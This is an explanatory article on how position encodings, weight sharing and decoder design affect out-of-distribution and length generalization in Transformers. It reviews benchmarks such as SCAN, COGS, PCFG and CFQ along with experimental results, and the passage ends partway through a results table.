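# Inductive biases in Transformers: how position encodings, weight sharing and decoder type affect out-of-distribution generalization

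## What it means for a Transformer to generalize out of distribution

The Transformer is a neural network architecture that turns one sequence of symbols into another, or continues a sequence one symbol at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Training adjusts a Transformer's numerical parameters until its outputs on a set of examples match the correct ones. The trained model usually does well on new inputs that resemble those examples, but results vary widely on inputs that differ systematically, such as longer sequences or familiar words combined in unfamiliar ways. Performance on these inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. It depends partly on design choices that make little difference on familiar data, including how the network represents word order,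 whether its layers share parameters, and how it produces its output.

### From tokens to output

The input to a Transformer is a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model) learned during training. At this point, identical tokens have identical vectors regardless of their position in the sequence.

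Attention then mixes the vectors. From each token's vector the network computes three more, known as the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the key's length d_k, and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The update is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

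Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

A token "attends to" another when it gives that token a large weight. Each layer of the original model runs eight attention operations, or heads, in parallel, so that different heads can attend to different tokens. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, using the same parameters at every position. Attention and the feed-forward step together make up a layer, and Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers with the same structure but separate parameters.

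Their model has two such stacks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the input, and every input token can attend to every other. The decoder generates the output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the chosen token becomes part of the decoder's input for the next step. The input influences the output through an additional attention operation in the decoder layers, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder. Generation stops when the decoder emits an end-of-sequence token.

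Many later models keep only one of the stacks. An encoder alone can assign a label to each input token. A decoder alone, the design of most current language models, treats input and output as one continuous text. For the task of reversing a number, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, give such a model the prompt `rev(1234)=`, and it must continue with `4321`.

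### Word order and the causal mask

During training, the decoder processes the whole correct output in one pass, so without a mask each position could attend to the token it has to predict. The causal mask prevents this by setting the attention score of every later position to minus infinity. Softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

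Without the mask, attention does not use position. Its weights depend only on the contents of the vectors, and a sum is the same in any order, so reordering the input tokens reorders the output vectors without otherwise changing them. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) derives this property, called permutation equivariance, for unmasked attention: Att(PX) = P Att(X), where X holds the token vectors and P is any reordering of them. Adding layers does not help, because the feed-forward step handles each vector separately. The word "dog" would have the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The standard remedy is a position encoding, which gives attention the absolute or relative positions of the tokens.

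The mask also carries information about order. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved that masked decoder attention is not permutation equivariant. The first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens, so a token's vector depends on what precedes it. One masked layer can't encode the order of the preceding tokens in the last token's vector, because the last token attends to all of them and adds up their values regardless of order. But after that layer, the preceding tokens' own vectors depend on their positions, and a second layer can use those differences. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) describes a six-layer decoder trained on three-digit addition, once with learned position encodings and once with none, a decoder-only setup known as NoPE. Accuracy was nearly perfect both times, but this result doesn't show how a NoPE model performs on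 longer numbers.

### Inductive bias

Suppose a network learns to copy strings of digits, and no training string has more than 16. One rule that fits the training data is to copy every digit. Another is to copy only the first 16. More training strings of the same lengths cannot separate these rules, since both make zero errors on them. Given 17 digits, however, the first rule outputs all 17 and the second outputs 16, and the trained network will still produce some output. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Its sources include the architecture and the training procedure.

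This suggests measuring the bias by training a network on deliberately ambiguous data and observing how it generalizes. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) used training sets as small as one example. LSTMs, an older type of network that processes tokens one after another, could learn rules based on counting, addition or multiplication from a single example. The standard architectures in the study differed strikingly in the rules they favored.

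A network's inductive bias is separate from its capacity. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which Adam Liška and colleagues trained LSTMs 50,000 times on a task that required combining known operations. Performance on the training data was almost perfect, but only about 2% of the runs got more than 80% of the new combinations right. Those few runs show that an LSTM can represent the general solution, even though training rarely found it. Much of the research on Transformer design tries to make training find general solutions more often.

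### New combinations and longer inputs

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers et al., 2019) separates five abilities that earlier work had grouped together as "compositional", two of which matter most here.

Systematicity is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of known parts and rules. A learner that knows "jump" and "jump twice", and then learns the verb "jax", should be able to carry out "jax twice". The term comes from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it in 1988 to argue against neural networks as models of the mind.

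Productivity is the ability to correctly handle sequences longer, or structures deeper, than any in training. A network trained on arithmetic with brackets nested at most two deep, such as 3 + (4 − (5 × 2)), would show productivity by correctly evaluating expressions with brackets nested five deep. Researchers use the term length generalization when they train a model on inputs up to a certain length and test it on longer ones.

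### The test tasks

The standard tests use artificial examples that a program generates from explicit rules, so the experimenter knows exactly which combinations and lengths the training set contains. Hupkes and colleagues give two reasons to avoid natural text. A model may fail only because the text contained too little evidence for the rule, or it may succeed by relying on memorized phrases.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands built from 13 words, each paired with its correct sequence of actions. For example, `jump opposite left and walk thrice` becomes `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`. In the length split, the training commands need at most 22 actions and the test commands need 24 to 48. Length here refers to the action sequence, since no command has more than nine words and the four-word command "jump around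 left thrice" already needs 24 actions. In the add-jump split, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, but includes every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look". The test set consists of commands like "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni concede that failure on these splits might merely confirm a basic principle of statistical learning, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answer that people do generalize to new data when it follows a rule they have learned, and that the training commands illustrate every modifier and connective the test requires. However, a network can fail the length split for lack of systematicity as well as productivity. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *The Devil is in the Detail* that the cutoff at 22 actions removes some combinations of words from training, and that these combinations make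 up 80% of the test set.

**PCFG.** PCFG SET, Hupkes and colleagues' own task, consists of nested operations on strings. For example, the input `append swap F G H , repeat I J` has the output `H G F I J I J`. "Swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, "repeat" doubles I J, and "append" joins the results. For the systematicity split, they removed four pairs of adjacent operations from training, including "append swap", so this example would belong to the test set. Both operations in a pair still occur in training, but never directly next to each other. In the productivity split, training examples have up to eight operations and test examples have between nine and 35.

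*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) pairs English sentences with logical formulas. `A cat smiled` becomes `cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`, where the numbers are word positions counted from zero and `smile.agent` marks the cat as the one smiling. The test set covers 21 kinds of novelty, with 1,000 sentences for each. Most put familiar words in new roles. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Two kinds nest clauses or prepositional phrases three to 12 deep, whereas training sentences nest them at most two deep ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced").

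*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduces CFQ, a dataset in which the task is to translate questions about films, people and companies into SPARQL, a database query language. For example, `Was M0 a screenwriter` becomes `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`, where M0 stands in for a name. The paper's main contribution is a way to split the data into training and test sets. It distinguishes atoms, the individual rules that generate an example, from compounds, the ways those rules combine. If "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" are in the training set, "Who produced Inception?" contains only known atoms but a new compound.

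Keysers and colleagues measure how far training and test differ by

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

where p and q are the shares of an atom or compound in the training and test sets and the sum runs over all of them. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5. For compounds they set it to 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. A search procedure then looks for splits with the largest possible compound divergence while holding atom divergence to 0.02 or less. The three resulting splits, known as MCD splits, reach a compound divergence of about 0.7, against zero for a random split. Length creeps in here too, since the training queries are on average 16 to 27% shorter than the test queries.

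**Algorithmic tasks** have simple, exact rules and mainly test productivity. Except for parity, the lengths in the table come from Ontañón and colleagues, who use the tasks alongside the four benchmarks above. Other experiments use different cutoffs.

| Task | Input | Output | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 367 and 1491 | 1858 | up to 8 digits | 9 or 10 digits |
| Reversal | 1 3 3 7 2 | 2 7 3 3 1 | up to 16 digits | 17 to 24 digits |
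| Copying (here twice over, or "duplication") | 1 3 5 7 2 | 1 3 5 7 2 1 3 5 7 2 | up to 16 digits | 17 to 24 digits |
| Cartesian product | 1 2 3 and a b | 1a 2a 3a 1b 2b 3b | up to 6 symbols per set | 7 or 8 symbols |
| Set intersection (do the sets overlap?) | a4 b1 f6 and f7 a4 c3 | true | up to 16 symbols per set | 17 to 24 symbols |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | 1 0 1 1 | odd | shorter strings | longer strings |

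Small details of format can change a task's difficulty. Ontañón and colleagues padded the numbers in the addition task to a fixed length so that the digits lined up, and found the task much harder without the padding. In parity, changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a network cannot ignore any part of the input, even though parity looks like the easiest task in the table.

### Scoring, and the trouble with familiar test data

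The usual score on these tasks is sequence-level accuracy, the share of outputs that are entirely correct. A network that copies 16 of 17 digits and stops gets no credit. The measure suits tasks with exact rules, but it falls as outputs get longer, even if accuracy per token stays the same. A network that gets each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets 90% of ten-token outputs entirely right but only 62% of 48-token outputs. Hupkes and colleagues controlled for this by training the same architectures on data that included long examples and comparing scores at equal length. The remaining gap comes from the lack of long examples in the original training data. On yes-or-no tasks such as set intersection and parity, guessing scores about 50%.

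Most of these datasets also have an ordinary test set, drawn at random from the training distribution. High accuracy on this set is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. In the copying example, both rules would score 100% on new strings of up to 16 digits. Kim and Linzen's networks got 96 to 99% of ordinary COGS test sentences right, but only 16 to 35% of the generalization set. Across runs that differed only in random seed, their generalization scores had a standard deviation of six to eight percentage points, while their ordinary test scores hardly changed.

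This causes a practical problem, because researchers need a score to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Keysers and colleagues recommend using a random split. They argue that tuning on data that resembles the test set leaks information about it, and that the result would show only that an architecture can be made to generalize in one particular way. Csordás and colleagues reply that almost any reasonable model scores close to 100% on familiar data, so researchers cannot use that score to distinguish good choices from bad ones. They would like future datasets to include a separate validation set for the harder split, and a test set that is harder still. COGS has no such validation set, so they had to use the generalization split itself to analyze when to stop training.

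## How position encodings, shared layers and decoders work

All three design choices can build a symmetry into the network, meaning a change to the input that leaves some part of the computation the same. With a relative position encoding, for example, the attention score between two words depends on how far apart they are, so it stays the same if both words move by the same amount. What the network learns about neighboring words at the start of a sentence then applies at the end too, even at positions that no training sentence reached. Similarly, weight sharing lets the network use an operation learned at one depth at other depths, and a copy decoder lets it apply what it learned about copying some words to other words.

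### The attention score and absolute positions

Before softmax, the score between a query at position i and a key at position j is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of both vectors. The network computes q_i as W_Q x_i and k_j as W_K x_j, where x_i and x_j are the two tokens' vectors and W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training.

A small task shows what each encoding changes. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) train a single attention head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. Suppose that number is 3 and the training sequences have at most 16 tokens. The head should attend from position 10 to position 7, and from position 40, which never occurs in training, to position 37.

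The original Transformer adds a position vector p_i to each token's vector before the first layer, so the score in that layer becomes

s_ij = W_Q(x_i + p_i) · W_K(x_j + p_j) / √d

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One compares the two tokens' contents, one compares their positions, and two compare one token's content with the other's position.

Vaswani and colleagues built the position vectors from sines and cosines:

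p_i[2m] = sin(i / 10000^(2m/D))
p_i[2m+1] = cos(i / 10000^(2m/D))

Here D is the length of the token vectors, and m numbers the pairs of coordinates from 0 to D/2 − 1. The fastest pair repeats about every six positions and the slowest about every 60,000. "Attention Is All You Need" uses these functions because a step of three positions, for example, rotates any given pair by the same angle wherever the step starts, which might make relative positions easy to learn. The dot product p_10 · p_7 does equal p_40 · p_37, but the learned matrices W_Q and W_K can break this equality, and the two mixed terms depend on the absolute positions. The network can therefore learn to treat the two cases alike, but the encoding doesn't force it to.

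The formula gives position 40 a vector, but the network was never trained on it. The slow pairs are a particular problem because 16 positions cover only a tiny part of their cycle. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) found in *Train Short, Test Long* that language models with sinusoidal encodings could handle no more than a few dozen tokens beyond their training length.

Learned absolute encodings replace the formula with one trainable vector per position. Vaswani and colleagues got nearly identical translation results with both versions, and GPT-3 uses the learned one. The learned version fails completely on inputs longer than those seen in training. Training on 16 tokens never adjusts p_37 or p_40, so they keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if training penalizes large parameters. Many models have no vectors beyond a maximum length. Training with randomly spaced position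 numbers can avoid this problem because it also trains the vectors for larger position numbers.

### Relative embeddings

Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, removed the absolute vectors and added a learned vector for the distance between the two tokens to the key:

s_ij = q_i · (k_j + a_ij) / √d
a_ij = w_clip(j − i, r)
clip(x, r) = max(−r, min(r, x))

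The clipping radius r is the largest distance that gets its own vector. Distances in both directions, plus zero, require 2r + 1 vectors, so a radius of 16 requires 33. Both cases in the example use w_−3, so they get the same score if the tokens have the same contents.

Since the query multiplies the distance vector, the preferred distance can depend on the word at the query position. In SCAN, a head could favor the previous word when the query comes from "twice" and a more distant word when it comes from "and". Shaw and colleagues also tried adding distance vectors to the values, but this didn't affect translation quality once the keys had them. Without position information, their model scored 12.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 25.8 for the full version. A radius of 2 was enough to reach 25.8.

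Clipping covers unseen lengths by giving every distance beyond the radius the same vector. With a radius of 16, tokens 20 and 30 places back get the same position vector, so a single attention layer can't distinguish their distances, although several layers together can pass information further. The shared vector also needs training. If the training sequences have 16 tokens, the largest distance is 15, so the model never trains w_−16, the vector it needs for every longer distance.

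### Biases on the score

A simpler method adds a single number to the score:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b(i, j)

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) expresses several encodings in this form. The table applies four of them to the example, using simple parameter values.

| Encoding | b(i, j) for a token at or before the query | Position 10 to 7 | Position 40 to 37 |
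|---|---|---|---|
| T5 bias | β_bucket(i − j) | β_3 | β_3 |
| ALiBi, m = 1/2 | −m(i − j) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| KERPLE, u = v = 1 | −u log(1 + v(i − j)) | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| FIRE, c = 1, L = 1 | f(log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c·max(L, i) + 1)) | f(0.58) | f(0.37) |

The T5 bias is named after the language model introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Each head learns 32 numbers, the β in the table, and uses one of them for each distance. Short distances each have their own number, while longer ones share. In an encoder, where half of the numbers are for tokens to the right, the formula in *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) gives distances 0 to 7 separate numbers but gives 46 to 63 the same one. A decoder only uses distances to the left, so it can separate more of them.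 Beyond 128, all distances share a number. As with Shaw's vectors, a shared number is useful only if some training sequence was long enough to train it.

ALiBi has no learned position parameters. Its slope m is fixed for each head, and Press and colleagues use 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 for a model with eight heads. They add the penalty without dividing it by √d. In the steepest head, a penalty of 1.5 gives the token three places back e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 times the weight of the current token, if both match the query equally well. In the shallowest head, the penalty is only 0.012, which hardly affects the weights. The penalty keeps growing linearly at longer distances. At position 40, the first token has a penalty of 19.5 in the steepest head, which effectively removes it, and 0.15 in the shallowest.

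The drawback is that ALiBi can't favor a particular distance over shorter ones. A head can use content to lower a token's score against itself, but among the earlier tokens the nearest one always has the smallest penalty. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer model with ALiBi learned to copy the previous token but not the one before it. The T5 bias doesn't have this restriction, since β_3 can be larger than β_1 and β_2. But neither bias depends on the query's content, so each favors the same distances whatever word is at the query position.

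KERPLE's penalty grows more and more slowly with distance, and the model learns u and v. FIRE, introduced in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023), uses a small learned network f. Its input is the distance on a logarithmic scale divided by the query's position on the same scale. This is always between 0 and 1, so even a distance of 39 lies within the interval f has been trained on. FIRE therefore avoids unfamiliar distances, but the two cases are no longer exactly equal, because the same three-token step becomes a smaller fraction as the sequence gets longer. The learned threshold L limits this effect by giving every query position below L the same denominator, so with L = 50 the two cases would match.

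### RoPE

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021), rotates queries and keys and then takes their dot product as usual. Unlike sinusoidal encodings, RoPE applies in every layer and leaves the values unchanged. *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) describes it as the mainstream choice for large language models, including Llama and Qwen.

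RoPE splits each query and key into d/2 pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position i, it turns pair m of the query by the angle iθ_m, and at position j it turns the same pair of the key by jθ_m, where

θ_m = 10000^(−2m/d), for m = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

Take one pair and let φ_q and φ_k be the directions of the two arrows before rotation. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. After rotation it is

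|q| |k| cos((φ_q + iθ) − (φ_k + jθ)) = |q| |k| cos(φ_q − φ_k + (i − j)θ)

The positions now appear only as the difference i − j. The full score is the sum of these terms over all pairs, divided by √d, so it also depends on the positions only through i − j. In matrix notation, with R_i for the rotation at position i, the proof is: (R_i q) · (R_j k) = qᵀ R_iᵀ R_j k = qᵀ R_(j−i) k.

In the fastest pair, θ is 1 radian. For a query at position 10 and a key at position 7, RoPE turns the query by 10 radians and the key by 7. At positions 40 and 37, it turns them by 40 and 37 radians. The angle between them changes by 3 radians in both cases, so the score is the same. A head can favor this distance by learning queries whose arrows start 3θ behind those of the keys in every pair. At a distance of three tokens, the rotation cancels this offset and every cosine reaches its maximum. Other distances can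 line up the fast pairs again after a full turn, but not the slow ones.

A query at position 40 can also attend to tokens 16 to 39 places back, distances that never occurred in training. RoPE removes the problem of unfamiliar positions, but it still computes scores at these unfamiliar distances, and training could not lower any that were too high.

Even if the new scores are low, equal scores do not produce equal attention weights, because softmax divides by a sum over all visible tokens. Singh and colleagues write the weight on the correct token in a sequence of n tokens as

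a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average of e^(s − s*) over the other tokens, s is such a token's score and s* is the correct one's. Suppose the correct token leads every other by 4, which makes ρ about 0.018. It then gets 86% of the attention at position 10 but only 58% at position 40. This dilution affects other relative encodings too, though a steep ALiBi head mostly escapes it because distant tokens add almost nothing to the sum.

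### NoPE

A NoPE decoder uses the plain score q_i · k_j / √d and gets information about token order only from the causal mask. Suppose every sequence begins with the same start token at position 1. A first-layer head can weight all visible tokens equally, and its values can contain a 1 for the start token and a 0 for every other token. The average is then 1/10 at position 10 and 1/40 at position 40, so it encodes how many tokens are visible.

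Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of a NoPE decoder can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can use them to compute a score of the form

q_i · k_j = f_content(q, k) + f_relative(i − j)

A NoPE model can therefore imitate a relative encoding. The theorems prove only that suitable parameters exist, and these may be hard to find because the averages get closer together at later positions. The averages at positions 7 and 10 are 0.143 and 0.100, a difference of 0.043, while those at positions 37 and 40 are 0.027 and 0.025, a difference of only 0.002. To treat the two pairs alike, the network has to convert these shrinking differences into equal steps, even for averages below 1/16, the smallest in training. NoPE needs no vector for a new position, but the model has to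 learn any symmetry between the two pairs during training.

### Weight sharing

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer applies its own function, with its own parameters, to the previous layer's output: h_1 = F_1(h_0), h_2 = F_2(h_1) and so on, where h_0 is the input. Weight sharing uses the same F in every layer. Ontañón and colleagues share all parameters among the encoder layers and, separately, among the decoder layers. This gives the following parameter counts for their smaller models on the addition task.

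| Layers in each stack | Separate parameters | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 243,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 480,000 | 125,000 |
| 6 | 717,000 | 125,000 |

One more layer in each stack adds about 118,000 parameters without sharing and none with sharing, although the extra layers still take computation to run.

Shared layers can be expected to generalize better because separate layers may have to learn the same operation several times. If a network processes PCFG-style inputs from the inside out, one operation per layer, then `repeat swap F G H` requires layer 1 to swap and layer 2 to repeat, while `swap repeat F G H` requires the reverse. With separate parameters, each layer needs its own version of both operations and can learn them only from examples where they occur at the right depth. If "swap" is never the sixth operation from the inside in training, layer 6 gets no training on it.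 With shared parameters, every "swap" trains the same function, which the network can then use at any depth. Shared layers therefore have a symmetry between levels of nesting, much as relative encodings have one between positions.

Trained networks may not divide computation this neatly. Ontañón and colleagues only hypothesize that shared layers make it easier to learn operations the network applies repeatedly.

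Sharing also reduces capacity. Six separate layers can do six different jobs, such as identifying words early on and assembling the output later. A shared layer has to do all of them with one set of parameters, although it can still behave differently on each pass because its input changes. Wider layers can make up for some of the lost capacity. Ontañón and colleagues' larger shared models, with vectors twice as long, have about 486,000 parameters at any depth, close to the 480,000 of four small separate layers. A comparison between shared and separate layers can therefore match either depth and width or the number of parameters, but usually not all three.

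The repeated part can also be a block of several layers. In a looped Transformer, D distinct layers run L times, giving a depth of D × L with the parameters of only D layers. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, trained a block of six layers with up to 12 loops, for a depth of up to 72 layers. At 12 loops, the standard design failed to train properly, and its training loss stayed high. They suspect that gradients, the signals that adjust the parameters, accumulate over repeated passes through the same layers, and that small increases in the size of the internal vectors compound from loop to loop. Feeding the result of each loop into every layer of the next kept training stable at 12 loops.

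In principle, a looped model could repeat its layers more times at test time to handle structures nested more deeply than any in training. But the layers may not work on the vectors they receive after more passes than they were trained for. Fu and colleagues found that their models improved as the number of loops approached the number used in training, and left larger numbers to future research.

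### Generating and copying

For a plain decoder to copy a 7 from the input, attention has to bring information about that token into the decoder's vector, and the output layer has to turn the vector back into a 7. The output layer has separate parameters for each token, so success with one token doesn't ensure success with another. At each step, the decoder also has to decide whether to stop by outputting the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Ontañón and colleagues found that the hard part of the duplication task was stopping after exactly two copies.

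The decoder also has to find the right input token. Distance within one sequence is straightforward, but distance between an output token and an input token has to be defined. Ontañón and colleagues number both sequences and give input token j the relative position j − i when output token i attends to it. In plain copying, the correct input token is then always at relative position 0. In their addition task, both numbers are padded to 12 symbols with a separator between them, so the digits that belong to output digit i are always at relative positions 0 and 13, whether the numbers have eight digits or ten. In reversal, however, output i of an n-digit sequence corresponds to input n + 1 − i, so the relative position changes at every step and also depends on n.

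In a decoder-only model, input and output form one sequence, so the distance back to the digit being copied depends on the input's length. After n digits and a separator, the next digit to copy is always n places back. A model trained to copy at most 16 digits has to look 17 places back for a 17-digit input, which it never had to do in training. A relative encoding makes "three places back" the same rule at every position, but the distance here grows with the input. The model can still find the digit another way, for example by matching the digits it has just produced with the same digits in the input and copying the one that follows.

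A copy decoder gives the network a direct way to output input tokens. It combines two probability distributions:

p = (1 − w) · p₁ + w · p₂

Here p₁ is the ordinary prediction over the vocabulary, p₂ is a distribution over the tokens in the input, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In Ontañón and colleagues' version, p₂ comes from an extra attention operation, whose query comes from the decoder's final vector and whose keys are the encoder's final vectors. The value at each input position is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the token at that position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The attention to a position therefore becomes probability for its token.

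Take the COGS example in which "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Suppose the ordinary prediction gives "hedgehog" a probability of just 0.05 in this role, but copy attention puts 0.9 on its position in the input. With w = 0.8, the combined probability is

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73

The copy mechanism treats words symmetrically. If attention selects the right position, the mechanism outputs whatever token is there, without separate rules for "hedgehog" and "cat". The symmetry is incomplete because the queries and keys still depend on the tokens' learned vectors, and a rare word may have a poor one.

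Copying helps only if the input and output share tokens, so it doesn't help in SCAN, where the input word "jump" has to become a different token, the action JUMP. Ekin Akyürek and Jacob Andreas proposed adding a learned dictionary to the copy mechanism to translate the selected word before output. Even with copying, the decoder generates tokens one at a time and has to predict when to stop.

### Sequence tagging

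In sequence tagging, an encoder processes the whole sentence, and a small output layer, or prediction head, chooses a label for each input token. There are as many labels as input tokens, so the model doesn't have to decide when to stop by predicting an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. It also predicts all labels in one pass, whereas an ordinary decoder predicts each token from its own earlier outputs, including any mistakes.

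For COGS, Ontañón and colleagues use five prediction heads. For each token, the heads predict its parent in the sentence structure, its role relative to that parent, its category, the determiner if it is a noun, and the verb's name if it is a verb. In `A cat smiled`, the labels for "cat" would include "smiled" as its parent, "agent" as its role and an indefinite determiner. A fixed program then turns the labels into the formula `cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`, so the model no longer has to produce the brackets, variable numbers and connectives in the right order.

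Ontañón and colleagues tried three ways to predict the parent label. The first predicts the parent's absolute position in the sentence, which is 2 for "smiled" when counting from zero. A parent at position 40 would then require a label that never occurred in training. The second predicts the relative position, which is the distance to the parent, here +1. This distance stays the same when the whole phrase moves to a later position, but a long clause between a subject and its verb can still create a new distance. The third adds an attention head whose weights point directly to the parent. This head compares the two tokens' vectors and doesn't use a fixed list of positions or distances, so it can point to any token in a sentence of any length.

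Tagging requires a person to find labels from which a program can rebuild the answer, and some tasks have no convenient set. In SCAN, a short command can produce far more actions than it has words, so the labels would have to describe repetition and the program would have to carry it out. Part of the generalization to longer outputs would then come from the program, which is written with the correct rule for every length.

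## Experiments that vary several design choices at once

In 2021, two groups separately tested these design choices in combination. Ontañón and colleagues at Google added relative positions, a copy decoder, more layers and weight sharing to a small Transformer, one after another, and tested the results on 12 datasets. Csordás and colleagues at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA compared standard Transformers with Universal Transformers, which in their version simply share weights across layers, each with absolute and relative positions. Both groups trained every model from scratch and got large gains. Csordás's group also found that ordinary training settings can matter as much as the architecture.

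### Adding one component at a time

Ontañón and colleagues started with a Transformer of about 240,000 parameters, with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and sinusoidal absolute position encodings. It got 13.7% of outputs entirely right, averaged over the 12 datasets. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of their best model at each stage.

| Model | Mean of 12 | Addition | Reversal | Duplication | PCFG productivity | PCFG systematicity | COGS |
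|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 13.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 17.4 | 43.4 | 17.7 |
| Relative embeddings, also from decoder to encoder | 35.4 | 98.8 | 78.7 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 35.3 | 25.9 |
| Relative embeddings and biases, copy decoder | 40.3 | 97.7 | 54.0 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 |
| The same with four wider, shared layers per stack | 52.7 | 99.1 | 77.1 | 88.2 | 58.9 | 79.1 | 47.5 |

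Addition, addition with negative numbers and reversal account for 21.3 of the 21.7 points by which relative positions raised the mean. For addition, using relative positions only inside the encoder and the decoder had no effect (0.4% accuracy). Accuracy rose to 98.8% only when attention from the decoder to the encoder used them too. This fits the layout of the task, since padding keeps corresponding digits at the same relative positions. With absolute positions, the network has to learn each output position separately, and in training the leading positions contain almost nothing but padding.

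On the duplication task, by contrast, relative positions within each stack raised accuracy from 0 to 48.6%, but extending them to decoder-to-encoder attention cut it to 1%. When the decoder writes the second copy of an n-digit sequence, the digit to copy is at relative position −n. The drop probably occurs because the test inputs have 17 to 24 digits and these models use one vector for all distances of 16 or more.

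Learned vectors for each distance worked better than learned biases, with means of 35.4% and 19.7%. On PCFG's systematicity split, using only biases within each stack reduced accuracy from 43.4% to 10.2%. This may be because different string operations require attention to different places, and a bias can't depend on the token at the query position.

The copy decoder had its largest effect on COGS, where it raised accuracy from 17.7% to 52.0% with absolute positions and from 15.9% to 51.1% with relative ones. The gain therefore hardly depended on the position encoding. With relative positions, both PCFG scores rose by about 15 points. As expected, copying didn't help on SCAN.

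The final step in the table combines more layers, wider layers and weight sharing. Without sharing, the larger model averaged 46.4%, so size and sharing each contribute about six points. Sharing raised the mean at all six model sizes the group tried. A model with four small shared layers per stack averaged 49.3% with about half the parameters of the original baseline.

On PCFG, weight sharing raised productivity and systematicity scores in models with four or six layers per stack, reaching 63.4% and 82.8% respectively, but lowered both in models with two. One would expect this pattern if sharing helps by letting the network repeat an operation, because two passes leave little room for repetition. On COGS, sharing lowered accuracy by two to six points at four of the six sizes and barely changed it at the other two.

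Some tasks remained hard for every design. On Cartesian products, almost all models scored 0 and the best got 5.4%. Training outputs for this task have at most 36 pairs, while test outputs can have 64. On SCAN's add-jump split, the best model got 1.7%. CFQ scores stayed between 27% and 33% regardless of architecture, but rose to as much as 55.5% when Ontañón and colleagues changed the output format. For a question like "Who directed and acted in M1 and M2?", the original format requires a separate line for each of the four combinations of verb and film. The new format lists the verbs and the films once, so the model no longer has to produce a Cartesian product.

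### The decision to stop

On SCAN's length split, Ontañón and colleagues got 0% accuracy with absolute position encodings and at most 19.6% with any design they tried. A year earlier, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) had shown in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that much of the failure on this split comes from the model's choice of when to end its output (the EOS decision).

The researchers trained some models in the usual way, with an EOS token at the end of every output, and others without any EOS tokens. Models trained without EOS tokens never learn to stop, so the researchers evaluated both kinds with a length oracle, which blocks the EOS token during testing and cuts off each output at the correct length. A model then gets credit for the right actions even if it would have stopped too early.

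The standard SCAN split also tests new combinations, because about 80% of its test commands contain a phrase like "run around right thrice", which is too long for the training set. Newman and colleagues therefore created splits with higher length cutoffs, which allow such commands into training. Csordás and colleagues used the same cutoffs to test their four designs, all of which had to end their output on their own. The table gives the median accuracy, in percent, of five runs.

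| Transformer | Cutoff 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newman and colleagues (absolute positions)** | | | | | | | |
| Usual training, stops on its own | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Usual training, length oracle | 53 | 51 | 69 | 76 | 74 | 78 | 97 |
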